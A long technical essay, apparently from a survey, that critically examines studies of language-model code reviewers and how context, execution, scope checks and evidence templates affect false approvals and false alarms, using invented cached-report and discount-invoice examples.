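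A system described as using "symbolic reasoning" may not trace code paths. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning*, İçöz and Biricik (2025) added a list of 20 common bug patterns and good practices to the prompts of three small, older models. One item covers unreachable code, such as statements after an early return, but the system doesn't work out any paths or their conditions.

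Their results don't show that the list helped. For the best model, GraphCodeBERT, all four scores with the list were the same as after training without it. For the other two models, each precision figure is the square of the matching recall figure (0.285 and 0.534, for example). A model that gave the same answer for every piece of code would get such scores if the researchers averaged them over the two classes, weighted by class size. The study was meant to measure false alarms and missed bugs, but its figures are too doubtful to support a conclusion about either.

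### Running the change

A reviewer that runs the code doesn't have to predict what it will do. With dynamic dispatch, for instance, the reviewer can see which function the program called. But each run shows only one path.

Test coverage is an easy first check, and it shows which changed lines the tests never run. The two original tests of the cached-report function both begin with an empty cache. They run seven of the function's eight statements, including three of the four lines that the change added. The line they miss is `return cached`, which leaks the report.

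A covered line is much less informative than an uncovered one, because the test in which Alice asks twice runs the remaining line and still misses the leak. A team could reasonably require an explanation for every changed line that the tests don't run, but full coverage shouldn't count as a reason to approve.

A reviewer can also write a test to try to trigger a suspected failure. If the test fails for the predicted reason, the reviewer has found a real path and an input that reaches it. *AnyPoC* (2026) proposes generating such tests automatically for bugs that language models report, because models can misread the conditions under which code runs and raise many false alarms.

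Failing to reproduce a bug is much weaker evidence. The test may use the wrong input, or the bug may depend on a database, a second server, a particular device or timing that the reviewer's environment doesn't reproduce. A rule that drops every finding without a reproduction would therefore discard real bugs, just as a rule that requires a proven path would, and it would probably discard the most in hard-to-test code.

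### A filter that tests the reviewer's fix

Jin and Chen used execution to correct models that rejected too much working code. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter steps in when a model rejects a function and proposes a fix. It runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description of the task. There are four main outcomes:

| Original code | Proposed fix | Interpretation | Verdict |
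|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | the fix was unnecessary | change to approval |
| passes | fails | the fix broke working code | change to approval |
| fails | passes | the fix repaired a real bug | keep the rejection |
| fails | fails | the extra tests or the fix may be wrong | use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the original verdict |

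The filter removed most of the false alarms on HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises:

| Model | False alarms before | False alarms after | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
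| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

On average, false alarms fell from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent on HumanEval, from 69.0 to 28.9 per cent on MBPP, and from 51.0 to 24.0 per cent on QuixBugs. False approvals rose slightly on all three benchmarks for every model except Gemini. On QuixBugs, each of the other four models wrongly approved one more program out of 40.

Gemini's false approvals fell on HumanEval and MBPP. The filter can't have caused this, because it never turns an approval into a rejection. The model probably gave different answers in a separate run, so some of the other small changes could also be due to chance. But a filter that sometimes overturns a correct rejection should raise false approvals slightly.

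The rise could be much larger in ordinary code review. The benchmark's tests evidently caught most of the buggy functions, since few got through. A plausible but wrong change passes the project's existing tests by definition, so catching it depends on the extra tests.

Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects the cached-report change and proposes moving the access check above the cache lookup. Both versions pass the existing tests. Unless one of the extra tests has Alice ask before Bob, both versions also produce the same outputs, so the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and approves the leak. The filter also approves the leak if the reviewer makes a mistake in the fix and the fixed version fails, even though the reviewer was right about the bug.

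The filter would be safer if it were used to flag doubtful rejections for a person to review. To reduce false approvals, it would have to run on approvals too, with tests designed to make the approved code fail.

### OpenAI's account of review at scale

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and presents automated review as a practical way to check it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer reads every internal pull request and that more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to it are positive.

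That figure is closer to a measure of false alarms than of false approvals, because developers can't react to a comment the reviewer never made. Missed bugs also become more dangerous if developers stop checking the code themselves, and Trębacz names over-reliance as a risk.

The talk also reports that reviewers with access to the whole repository did significantly better than those that saw only the diff. One likely reason is that tracing a code path often requires seeing callers outside the diff.

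## Choosing how much code the reviewer sees

A team can choose among several inputs for its reviewer, and each can hide something that matters:

| Input | What the reviewer gets | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | the changed lines and a few lines around them | the rest of the function and everything outside it |
| Diff with whole files | every file the change touches | callers and definitions in other files |
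| Program slice | the statements that affect the changed ones or depend on them | anything the slicing tool doesn't follow |
| Free search | any file in the repository, on request | whatever the reviewer doesn't think to look for |

### A change that breaks another file

In this invented example, a shop's developer decides that discounts should be fractions instead of percentages:

```diff
 def discount(customer):
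-    return 20 if customer.is_member else 0
+    return 0.2 if customer.is_member else 0

 def price(item, customer):
-    return item.cost * (100 - discount(customer)) / 100
+    return item.cost * (1 - discount(customer))
```

The two edits agree with each other, and every price in this file is the same as before. But a function in the invoicing file also calls `discount`, and it still expects a percentage:

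```python
def invoice_total(items, customer):
    total = sum(item.cost for item in items)
    return total * (100 - discount(customer)) / 100
```

A member who orders goods worth £100 used to get an invoice for £80. After the change the invoice is for £99.80. Nothing crashes, and the tests for the first file all pass.

The problem is outside both the diff and the changed file. A slice includes it only if the slicing tool works forward from the changed lines and crosses into other files. A backward slice, which collects the code that affects the changed lines, would include `is_member` but miss the invoice code. A reviewer that can search the code freely could find the caller quickly, but only if it decides to search for `discount(`.

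### Wrong assumptions and wrong reasoning

A reviewer that approves the discount change from the diff alone has read the diff correctly but wrongly assumed that every other caller expects a fraction. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents completion semantics, a formal account of this kind of mistake.

A piece of code with its surroundings missing could belong to many different programs. Liu and colleagues call each of these programs a completion, and they call the set of completions that a reader is willing to consider a completion model. The two basic claims about a piece of code then have different standards:

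```text
"it has a bug"  is correct if at least one completion in the set has the bug
"it is safe"    is correct if every completion in the set is safe
```

Their simplest example is a C function that saves `s->a` in a variable `p`, sets all of `s` to zero, and returns `p[0]`. If `a` is an array stored inside `s`, the function always returns zero. If `a` is a pointer to memory somewhere else, the function may return anything. The code shown doesn't include the definition of `s`, so `a` could be either, and "it always returns zero" is wrong unless the reader has grounds to rule out a pointer.

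The choice of completions can also determine whether a bug report is correct. An AI-generated report to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, claimed that copying a string could overflow a 40-byte buffer. The code checks the string's length just before copying it, so no overflow is possible if the function that produces the string reports its length correctly, as cURL's does. But Liu and colleagues could write a version of that function that compiles, reports a length of 20 and returns a longer string, which would make the overflow real. A rule that admits any code that compiles would therefore make almost any bug report correct and almost any approval wrong.

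A model can therefore fail by making wrong assumptions about the missing code or by reasoning badly from correct ones. Showing the model more code can correct wrong assumptions, as it would for the discount change. It is much less likely to help a reviewer that overlooks the early return in the cached-report example, because the return is already in the diff.

Liu and colleagues argue that models will always have to make such assumptions, since adding code usually just moves the boundary between what the model sees and what it doesn't. For example, a reviewer who opens `invoice_total` can then ask what calls it. The argument holds for large programs, but a code reviewer is better placed than the theory suggests, because the missing code exists and the reviewer needs only the parts on which the verdict depends.

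Liu and colleagues have a model write the missing code that would make a reported bug happen, and then consider whether that code is realistic, to expose the model's assumptions. Before approving a change, a reviewer could similarly ask what code elsewhere would make the change wrong. For the discount change, the reviewer can search for any caller that still divides by 100.

### Eight models that did worse with more context

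If missing code causes false approvals, supplying it should help. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found the opposite. The benchmark contains 350 pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, with the human reviewers' comments as the answer key. Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them, with three versions of the input:

- **Setting A** has the diff, a short summary of the change written by a model, and basic details such as the title. It averages about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
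- **Setting B** adds code from the changed files and, for some projects, notes on how configuration values reach the code that uses them, for about 2,200 tokens in all.
- **Setting C** also adds an outline of the tests, for about 2,500 tokens.

Each review gets a score from 0 to 1. The largest part of the score depends on how many of the human comments the model matched. Invented claims and repetition lower the score.

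| Model | A: diff | B: with surrounding code | C: with tests too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

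Every model scored lower in B and C than in A, with scores falling by 15 to 36 per cent from A to C. Kumar says that all eight models declined at each step, but both Mistral models scored slightly higher in C than in B. Even with the diff alone, the models found only 21 to 31 per cent of the issues that people had raised.

All eight models read the same prepared inputs, so a flaw in the added material would have worsened all their results. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be.

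### Does distraction explain the drop?

Kumar's explanation is attention dilution, meaning that when changed and unchanged code appear in one long stream of text, the model spreads its attention over both and loses track of the changed lines. The main evidence is that Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10 on "contextual" pull requests. Surrounding code should help most on these, because the issue supposedly depends on unchanged code in the same file.

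The other pull requests fit this explanation less well. If extra code distracted the models from the changed lines, they should also have missed more of the problems visible in those lines. On pull requests with such problems, Sonnet's score rose from 0.18 to 0.19, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.21 to 0.19 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.15 to 0.13. Kumar also accepts that 500 more tokens are too few to explain the decline by themselves and concludes that the models handle the added content badly, but the experiment didn't measure attention.

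The way Kumar built the inputs suggests other causes. The added code came from the files as they were before the change, so in settings B and C the model read an old version of a function next to a diff that altered it. A model that mistook the old version for the current one could easily report a problem that the change had fixed.

The diff was also incomplete. Kumar limited it to between 800 and 1,200 tokens and at most four files, while the median pull request in the benchmark touches six. The code from the changed files could take up 400 to 800 tokens, but the whole input grew by only about 200 between A and B, so something else may have shrunk to make room. If that was the diff, the models saw less of the change when they were given the surrounding code.

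### Could the human comments produce the drop?

The answer key could also favour the diff. GitHub shows reviewers the diff, so they probably comment most on the code it shows. In 232 of the 350 pull requests, Kumar classified the issue as directly visible in the changed lines. A model that reads more of the file may raise correct points that no human reviewer mentioned.

Kumar's scoring doesn't treat such a point as an invention, but it can still lower the model's score. The direct penalties are small, since the share of comments that match a human one has a weight of 0.05, and an excess of unmatched comments has a weight of 0.10. The score would fall more if a point about the surrounding code took the place of one that a person had made, which may happen because the instructions aim for four to six issues per pull request. On a pull request with five human comments, one fewer match lowers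 the score by 0.08 through recall alone. No model's average fell by that much between A and C.

The "contextual" label is doubtful for a related reason. Kumar assigned it by comparing the positions of the human comments with the changed lines, but a comment's position doesn't show what the reviewer needed to know. Someone who wrote "this breaks the invoices" next to the new `return 0.2` would be commenting on a changed line, even though the problem is in another file.

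So the labels could produce a drop of this size, but some evidence suggests they aren't the whole cause. Kumar had a second judge model rescore ten of the pull requests. The two judges agreed more closely in setting C, which Kumar attributes to an increase in invented claims. Missing labels wouldn't explain that increase, but the old code might. The second judge also ranked the three settings in the same order, but it used the same human comments, so its ranking can't rule out a bias in them.

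Kumar has released the outputs, so someone could settle much of this by checking the unmatched comments in each setting. Until someone does, Kumar's advice to give reviewers only the diff goes further than the evidence supports. The experiment tested small, fixed packets of partly outdated code. It didn't test whole files or let any model search for more code.

### Slices of code that failed in production

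*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a different answer key and got the opposite result. Lu, Jiang and colleagues worked with C++ code from a short-video company, apparently Kuaishou, where several of them had worked. They traced faults that had cost the company money to the merge requests that introduced them. A reviewer gets credit for finding the fault, whether or not anyone had commented on it at the time.

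They compared four inputs:

- the diff
- the whole function around each change
- "Left Flow", a slice that follows the variables the function assigns to, along with the branches and loops around them
- "Full Flow", which also follows the values the function reads and adds the signatures (names, inputs and return types) of the functions it calls

With Llama 3.1 405B as a single reviewer, the averages over three runs were:

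| Input | Known faults found | Comments that were irrelevant or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | 23.7% | 96.7% |
| Whole function | 31.9% | 97.0% |
| Left Flow | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| Full Flow | 39.3% | 94.5% |

More context helped here without making the comments noisier. After the system filtered the comments, the slices each still found 20.0 per cent of the faults, compared with 11.1 per cent for the two simpler inputs. But the sample is small, since the scores move in steps of 2.22 points, which implies about 45 faults. Full Flow therefore found roughly seven more faults than the diff did.

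Lu and colleagues prefer Left Flow and suggest that the longer slice distracts the model, but the two slices differed by about one fault, which is too little to support either claim. The reviewer caught partly different faults with each input, and even with the weaker inputs it found some that it missed with the slices. A team with the resources might run the reviewer on more than one input.

This result may differ from Kumar's because human reviewers comment mainly on the diff, and the company's faults had all got past human review. The studies also differ in language, model and kind of context, so the contrast doesn't prove this. The slices contained only code connected to the change, and the reviewer saw the new version of that code.

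Neither slice would have exposed the broken invoices. Both start from the changed function and look at its variables or the functions it calls, but `invoice_total` calls the changed function.

### Retrieved snippets and free search

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how often a reviewer needs code beyond the diff. Their dataset covers 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, with 391 issues from human reviews and 1,114 that models found and engineers confirmed. The engineers judged how much context a reviewer would need to raise each issue. The diff was enough for 754 of the 1,505 issues (50 per cent). Another 518 (34 per cent) required the whole file, and 233 (15 per cent) required other files or the pull request's description.

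By that count, a reviewer limited to the diff lacks what it needs for half the issues. Models given only the diff, title and description still did fairly well on those issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 38.6 per cent of the issues that supposedly needed the repository, compared with 45.8 per cent of the diff-level issues. It may have guessed correctly about the missing code, or the description may have been enough.

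Zhang and colleagues then added three snippets of code from the repository, chosen by a search for similar words or similar meaning. They conclude that the effect depends heavily on the model, with a 31 per cent fall in F1 for Sonnet under word search and a large gain for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both effects seem to come from a mix-up in a table. The recall figures for word search match the paper's own breakdown by type of issue only if the rows belong to different models. With the names corrected, the pattern nearly disappears:

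| Model | F1, no added code | F1, word search (names corrected) | F1, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

Showing the reviewer three snippets that resemble the change made almost no difference. This is not very surprising, because similar code may not call the changed code or depend on it. In the discount example, a similarity search might return another pricing function but miss the invoice code.

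Letting the model choose what to read had a much larger effect. When Sonnet worked as an agent in Claude Code, 39.9 per cent of its comments were correct, up from 8.7 per cent, but it found only 10.1 per cent of the known issues, down from 42.9 per cent. The other four models found between 3 and 5 per cent of the issues as agents, and the share of their comments that were correct rose much less.

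This would be a poor tradeoff for a gate that approves any change in which the reviewer finds no problems. The agents did relatively better on issues that involved other files, but Sonnet still found fewer of those as an agent (13.8 per cent) than from the diff alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents focus too much on distant code and miss obvious problems in the diff.

The agents may also have reported less. Sonnet made about one comment for every 11 patches as an agent, compared with nearly two per patch without tools. Claude Code's instructions on what is worth reporting could explain much of the gap. The agent results also contain errors. Sonnet's figures for the three types of issue imply that it found 13.9 per cent overall, not 10.1.

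These experiments therefore show that access to the repository doesn't guarantee a thorough review, but not that searching the repository makes a reviewer miss bugs. A team could ask an agent to review the whole diff first, then search for the callers and definitions its conclusions depend on.

### Remembering what earlier rounds found

Reviewers can also lose track of code and comments from earlier in the same review. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of projects on the review tool Gerrit in which nearly half of the changes took more than one round. The paper's own benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 review tasks averaging 3.8 rounds each. The model receives the current diff, any linked issues and the discussion so far. It has to list the defects and say whether each one is new, still open, resolved, or back after a fix.

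The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found 63.0 per cent of the defects, and 57.9 per cent of the defects it reported were real (an F1 of 0.551). When models correctly identified a defect, they gave its state correctly 44 to 80 per cent of the time. These results are weak, given that people had already described many of the defects in the discussion.

Most mistakes about a defect's state would annoy developers more than they would harm the code. The most common, at 38.3 per cent, was reporting a resolved defect as new. The dangerous mistake, calling an open defect resolved, made up 16.0 per cent.

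Zheng and colleagues also had programmers sort the missed defects by cause:

| Cause | Share of missed defects |
|---|---|
| Forgot an unresolved defect from an earlier round | 25.1% |
| Missed an effect on distant code, such as another file | 23.4% |
| Missed a defect that requires understanding what the code should do | 22.3% |
| Took a partial fix for a complete one | 15.2% |
| Believed the developer without checking the code | 6.5% |
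| Other | 7.5% |

Forgetting, partial fixes and misplaced trust account for 46.8 per cent of the misses, and showing the reviewer more of the repository might not prevent any of them. Suppose a reviewer points out the broken invoices. The developer corrects `invoice_total` and replies that all callers are now fixed, but a function that emails quotes still expects a percentage. The new diff shows a good fix to `invoice_total` but doesn't include the quote function.

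A simple precaution is to keep the list of open findings outside the model, give the model the list in every round, and let it close a finding only after checking the current code. For a finding about callers, the model has to search for all the callers again.

Performance also tended to fall in later rounds. Haiku's F1 dropped from 0.65 in round two to 0.52 in round eight, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.60 to 0.50 after peaking at 0.62 in round seven. Few tasks last that long, so the later figures are unreliable. About two thirds of the benchmark's defects concern readability, structure or missing tests. A change can have several of these and still be correct, so the results are better evidence about memory than about false approvals.

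### Checking the scope of a change

A reviewer can use the change's stated purpose to decide which code to look up. Suppose the pull request for the discount change has the title "Return discounts as fractions" and contains two further edits:

| Changed region | Serves the stated purpose? | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| `discount` returns 0.2 instead of 20 | yes | find everything that uses the result |
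| new formula in `price` | yes | check that prices stay the same |
| deletes a line that gave suspended customers no discount | no | find out what does that job now |
| longer timeout for the payment service | no | ask for a separate pull request |

The check has four steps.

1. **Match each changed region to the purpose.** The reviewer goes through the diff and writes down how each region serves the purpose in the title, description or linked issue. A region without a reason may be a mistake or a second change that nobody mentioned. The reviewer should also work in the other direction and look for parts of the purpose that no region carries out.

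2. **Explain every deletion.** A deleted line leaves nothing in the new code to examine, so a reviewer who reads only the result won't notice it. For each deletion, the reviewer should work out what the old line did and then either find the code that now does it or establish that nothing needs to. "Moved elsewhere" is an acceptable answer only if the reviewer has found the new location and confirmed that the same paths still reach it.

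3. **List affected callers.** If the change alters what a function accepts, returns, raises or modifies, the reviewer lists the code that uses it and checks each use against the new behaviour. This is the step that catches the invoices. A search by name is a good start, but it can miss calls that the program chooses at run time, subclasses that replace the function, and other programs that read the same data. If the reviewer can't complete the list, it should say so instead of treating the callers it found as all of them.

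4. **Split unrelated or very large changes.** A reviewer who is happy with the discounts would approve the timeout along with them. Separate requests give each change its own purpose, tests and verdict.

Changes should be split by purpose, not by file. If the developer put the new `discount` function in one pull request and the corrected invoice code in another, each would look tidy, but merging the first alone would produce wrong invoices. A change to a function belongs with the updates to its callers, even if that makes the diff longer. For a function with hundreds of callers, the developer could add a second function that returns a fraction, move the callers to it in batches, and then delete the old function.

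None of these benchmarks tests the four steps as a procedure, so there is no measure of how many false approvals they would prevent. The third step has the strongest indirect support, since effects on distant code caused nearly a quarter of the misses in MCR-Bench. The steps could also cause false alarms, for example if a reviewer rejects a small clean-up just because the description doesn't mention it.

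### How large is too large?

Smaller changes should be easier for both people and models to review, but these benchmarks give little evidence of where to set a limit because their designers removed the largest changes before testing any model. Zhang and colleagues excluded pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, a limit they based on Google's guidance for human reviewers. No pull request in Kumar's benchmark adds more than 797 lines, and Zheng and colleagues excluded pull requests that began with more than ten commits. The published scores therefore don't measure how well models review a 5,000-line change from a coding agent, and they may not carry over to one.

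The earlier comparison of injected and real bugs couldn't isolate the effect of a change's size. A better test would take changes with several independent parts, put a bug in one part, and have a reviewer judge that part alone and inside the full change. The bug would be identical in both versions, so any difference in false approvals would come from the extra code. The same design could test the effect of mixing purposes in one change, by comparing extra parts that serve the stated purpose with parts of equal length that don't.

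## Requiring cited evidence for an approval

One failing input is enough to reject a change, but an approval has to hold for every input. AI reviewers sometimes approve a change without giving any reasons. One remedy is to make the reviewer write out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict and support each claim with a file and line reference, a quotation or command output.

### A template to fill in before the verdict

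Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a method of this kind at Meta. They call it semi-formal reasoning, because the model writes in ordinary English but has to follow the structure of a proof. In their main task, an agent reads two patches for the same bug and decides whether the project's tests would give the same results with both. It can search the repository and run small scripts to check how the language behaves, but it can't run the project's own code. Before answering, it fills in a template:

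1. Define what the answer means. Two patches are equivalent if the project's tests pass and fail in the same way with both.
2. State the premises, meaning what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each relevant test, trace the code with each patch in place and predict whether the test will pass.
4. Look for a counterexample. To call the patches different, the agent must name a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To call them equivalent, it must explain why no such test exists.
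5. Draw the conclusion from the definition and the predicted results.

The templates for locating bugs and answering questions about code also ask for the file and line of each function the agent relies on.

Comparing two patches is a different task from reviewing one, but it can lead to a similar error. If only one patch works, an agent that calls the two equivalent has in effect approved the broken one.

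### The `format()` that wasn't Python's

One pair of patches changes how Django prints the last two digits of a year. The year 476 should come out as "76". Slightly simplified, the patches compute it like this:

```python
format(year, "04d")[-2:]    # Patch 1
'%02d' % (year % 100)       # Patch 2
```

Without the template, the agent worked out both lines by hand. Python's built-in `format(476, "04d")` gives "0476", which ends in "76", and the remainder when 476 is divided by 100 is also 76. The agent concluded that the patches were equivalent.

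The template required the agent to trace the call to `format`, so it searched for the definition. On line 340 of the same file, it found that Django's date module defines its own `format()`. Python looks for a name in the module before the built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls Django's version, which expects a date. That function tries to read the day of the number 476, and Python raises an error because an integer has no day. Patch 1 therefore fails the test for early years, and Patch 2 passes it.

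The agent could search the repository with or without the template, so access to the code does not explain the difference. Without the template, nothing prompted it to look up a function instead of assuming what the function did.

### Results by task and model

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 with and without the templates. These are the results for agents that could search the code:

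| Task | Model | Accuracy without template | Accuracy with template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 170 hard pairs of patches | Opus | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 → 28 |
| Compare 200 patches with the official fix | Opus | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 → 38 |
| Compare 200 patches with the official fix | Sonnet | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 → 43 |
| Answer 15 questions about code | Opus | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11 → 20 |
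| Answer 15 questions about code | Sonnet | 84.2% | 84.8% | 18 → 25 |
| Locate 43 Java bugs | Opus | 60.5% | 72.1% | not given |
| Locate 90 Java bugs | Opus | 43.3% | 47.8% | not given |
| Locate 90 Java bugs | Sonnet | 31.1% | 30.0% | not given |

For the Java bugs, the agent reads a failing test and lists up to five places where the fault might be. It succeeds if the list covers every place the developers' fix changed.

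The template helped Opus on every task, but it helped Sonnet only when there was an official fix to compare against. The paper's text gives Sonnet's score on the code questions without the template as 85.3 per cent, which would mean the template slightly lowered its score rather than slightly raising it. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. Opus located four more of the 90 Java bugs with the template, and there were only 15 code questions, so a single answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

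The 93 per cent is the paper's main result, but an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have the official fix or the new tests that came with it. A program that only measured how similar the two patches looked got 73 per cent right on the same task, though Ugare and Chandra chose its cut-off using the same data.

On that task, letting Opus search the repository didn't help by itself. It scored 87.5 per cent in a single call with the full text of the changed files and 87.0 per cent as an agent without the template. Its score improved only when it used the template, which specified what it had to establish. The template also roughly doubled the number of steps, and some of the benefit could come from the extra work, because more effort also reduced false approvals in the Django experiment.

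### Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms

The 170 hard pairs are the best guide to false approvals, because Ugare and Chandra report the two kinds of error separately. Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs rose only from 78.6 to 82.9 per cent, while accuracy on equivalent pairs rose from 78.0 to 93.0 per cent. The percentages imply these counts:

| Pairs | Number | Errors without template | Errors with template |
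|---|---|---|---|
| One patch passes, the other fails | 70 | 15 | 12 |
| Both patches pass | 100 | 22 | 7 |

The template removed 18 errors. Fifteen were false alarms, in which the agent saw a difference between two patches that both worked, and only three resembled false approvals. A reduction of three could easily be luck. Even if the template fixed three of these errors and introduced none, the exact McNemar test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.125.

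The template can remove false alarms. In one of the code questions, Opus had to say whether two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ table differ. Without the template, it warned about what would happen if the program passed an invalid key. With the template, it had to trace where the keys came from, and it found that the program could never pass an invalid one.

The template can also help an agent find real faults. In another pair of Django patches, one left out a change to the code that handles user sessions, and only the agent with the template noticed that this would make existing tests fail.

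### Long traces with a gap in them

In about half of the 19 errors that remained on the hard pairs, the agent missed a difference in how the patches ran, usually because it overlooked part of a test or didn't trace every relevant path. Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the remaining errors on the 200 patches: the agent assumed what a function did instead of tracing it, guessed an outside library's behaviour from its function names, or noticed a real difference and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. The template includes an instruction to trace the code, but nothing checks that the agent has followed it.

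A long trace can also make a wrong answer look well supported. One question was whether a Python program needed its check for a missing build directory. With the template, Opus traced five functions, found that the directory setting could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. But the check was redundant, because code that runs later already handles an empty setting. Opus's trace stopped before that code, so its answer would be wrong even if every step it described was correct.

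This mistake would cause a false alarm in a review of a change that deleted the check. The same kind of gap causes a false approval when the missing step is the one that fails.

### The template on newer models

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the template on Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models, as a baseline for its own system, AGINT. The agents judged whether a single patch would pass the project's tests. They could read the tests but couldn't run anything or see the official fix, so the task is closer to ordinary review than comparing two patches is. Half of the patches in each of the two test sets were wrong.

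The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply these counts for Opus 4.8. The AGINT figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | SWE-bench-Live: wrong patches approved (of 64) | SWE-bench-Live: correct patches rejected (of 64) | DeepSWE: wrong patches approved (of 100) | DeepSWE: correct patches rejected (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 35 | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| Template | 36 | 4 | 57 | 5 |
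| AGINT | about 29 | about 9 | about 53 | about 5 |

The template barely changed the number of false approvals. It did no better with GLM-5, an open-weight model, which approved 54 of the 64 wrong SWE-bench-Live patches without it and 53 with it. When GLM-5 had to locate Java bugs, it ranked the faulty lines lower with the template than without. (A run that ends without a verdict counts as an error, so some of these approvals may be unfinished reviews.)

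Ugare and Chandra suggest that the template may help less when a model is already strong. That doesn't explain these results very well, because Opus 4.8 approved more than half of the wrong patches with or without the template, so it had plenty of room to improve. The change of task may matter more, since the template was most useful when the agent had a second patch to compare.

The comparison makes the original results a weak basis for expecting fewer false approvals from a current model. It doesn't refute them, because the plain agent and the template each had only one run and the researchers were promoting a rival system.

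### Three ways for a citation to fail

A reviewer can fill in every field of a template and still be wrong. Suppose it approves the cached-report change, in which line 4 returns a cached report, line 5 checks access, and line 9 returns a newly built report. The function is the whole of an invented file, `reports.py`. Each of these approvals fails for a different reason:

| What the reviewer writes | What is wrong | Question that exposes it |
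|---|---|---|
| "`reports.py:14` checks access." | The file has only nine lines. | Does the cited line exist? |
| "`reports.py:5` checks access before the function returns any report." | Line 5 is real, but the return on line 4 comes before it. | Does the code do what the reviewer claims? |
| "`reports.py:5` checks access, and every path to the return on line 9 passes through it. So nobody gets a report without a check." | Both claims about the code are true, but they leave out the return on line 4. | Do the claims together justify the verdict? |

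A program can easily check that a cited line exists and that the quotation matches it. This catches invented references, but a reviewer can quote a real line and still misunderstand it.

Checking what the code does is harder. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked Gemini models whether a C loop could read outside a string. The loop continues while this condition holds:

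```c
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

In several runs, the model quoted the condition accurately and said the access was safe because the loop checks that `i` is less than `len`. But C evaluates the left side of the condition first, so the program reads `str[i]` before it checks `i`. If the loop starts beyond the end of the string, the first read is out of bounds. A tool that matched quotations to the source would have found nothing wrong.

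Static analysis can check some claims about code, such as whether one line always runs before another. For less precise claims, a team can use a second model. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes using a model to check whether review comments have a basis in the code. In tests on projects at the software company Atlassian, it reached an F1 score of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009, and 67 per cent of its assessments agreed with developers' preferences. This should help mainly with false alarms, since there are no comments to check when a reviewer simply approves a change.

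### Turning claims into logic

A program can check whether claims justify a verdict if the claims are in a form it can process. Sistla and colleagues have a model translate its explanation into short formal statements called predicates, then use Datalog, a logic programming language, to test whether the predicates support the answer.

Their predicates describe matters such as where a value flows and which condition controls a line. An invented set for the cached-report change might look like this, where `:-` means "if" and `!` means "not":

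```text
returns_report(4).
returns_report(9).
access_check(5).
dominates(5, 9).

guarded(L)   :- access_check(C), dominates(C, L).
unguarded(L) :- returns_report(L), !guarded(L).
```

The first four lines are the reviewer's claims, and the last two state the rule. From these, the program deduces that line 4 returns a report without a check, so it would reject an approval. But if the reviewer left out `returns_report(4)`, the program would find no problem. Sistla and colleagues check only that the claims support the answer. They leave checking the claims against the code to future work, perhaps by having a static tool produce the facts.

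In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It got 8 of the 20 questions wrong, and the program caught six of these errors. In all six, the model had classified different code as equivalent, a mistake that resembles a false approval. One involved the loop above, where the model missed the effect of swapping the two halves of the condition. The program detected that the access now depended on the length check.

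The program was also very strict. It accepted only three of the eight equivalent pairs and contradicted three of the model's correct answers. It treated functions with different names as different, and it couldn't match a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements. The researchers picked the 20 questions by hand and chose 15 of them because the method could handle them, so it would probably reject more equivalent code in ordinary use.

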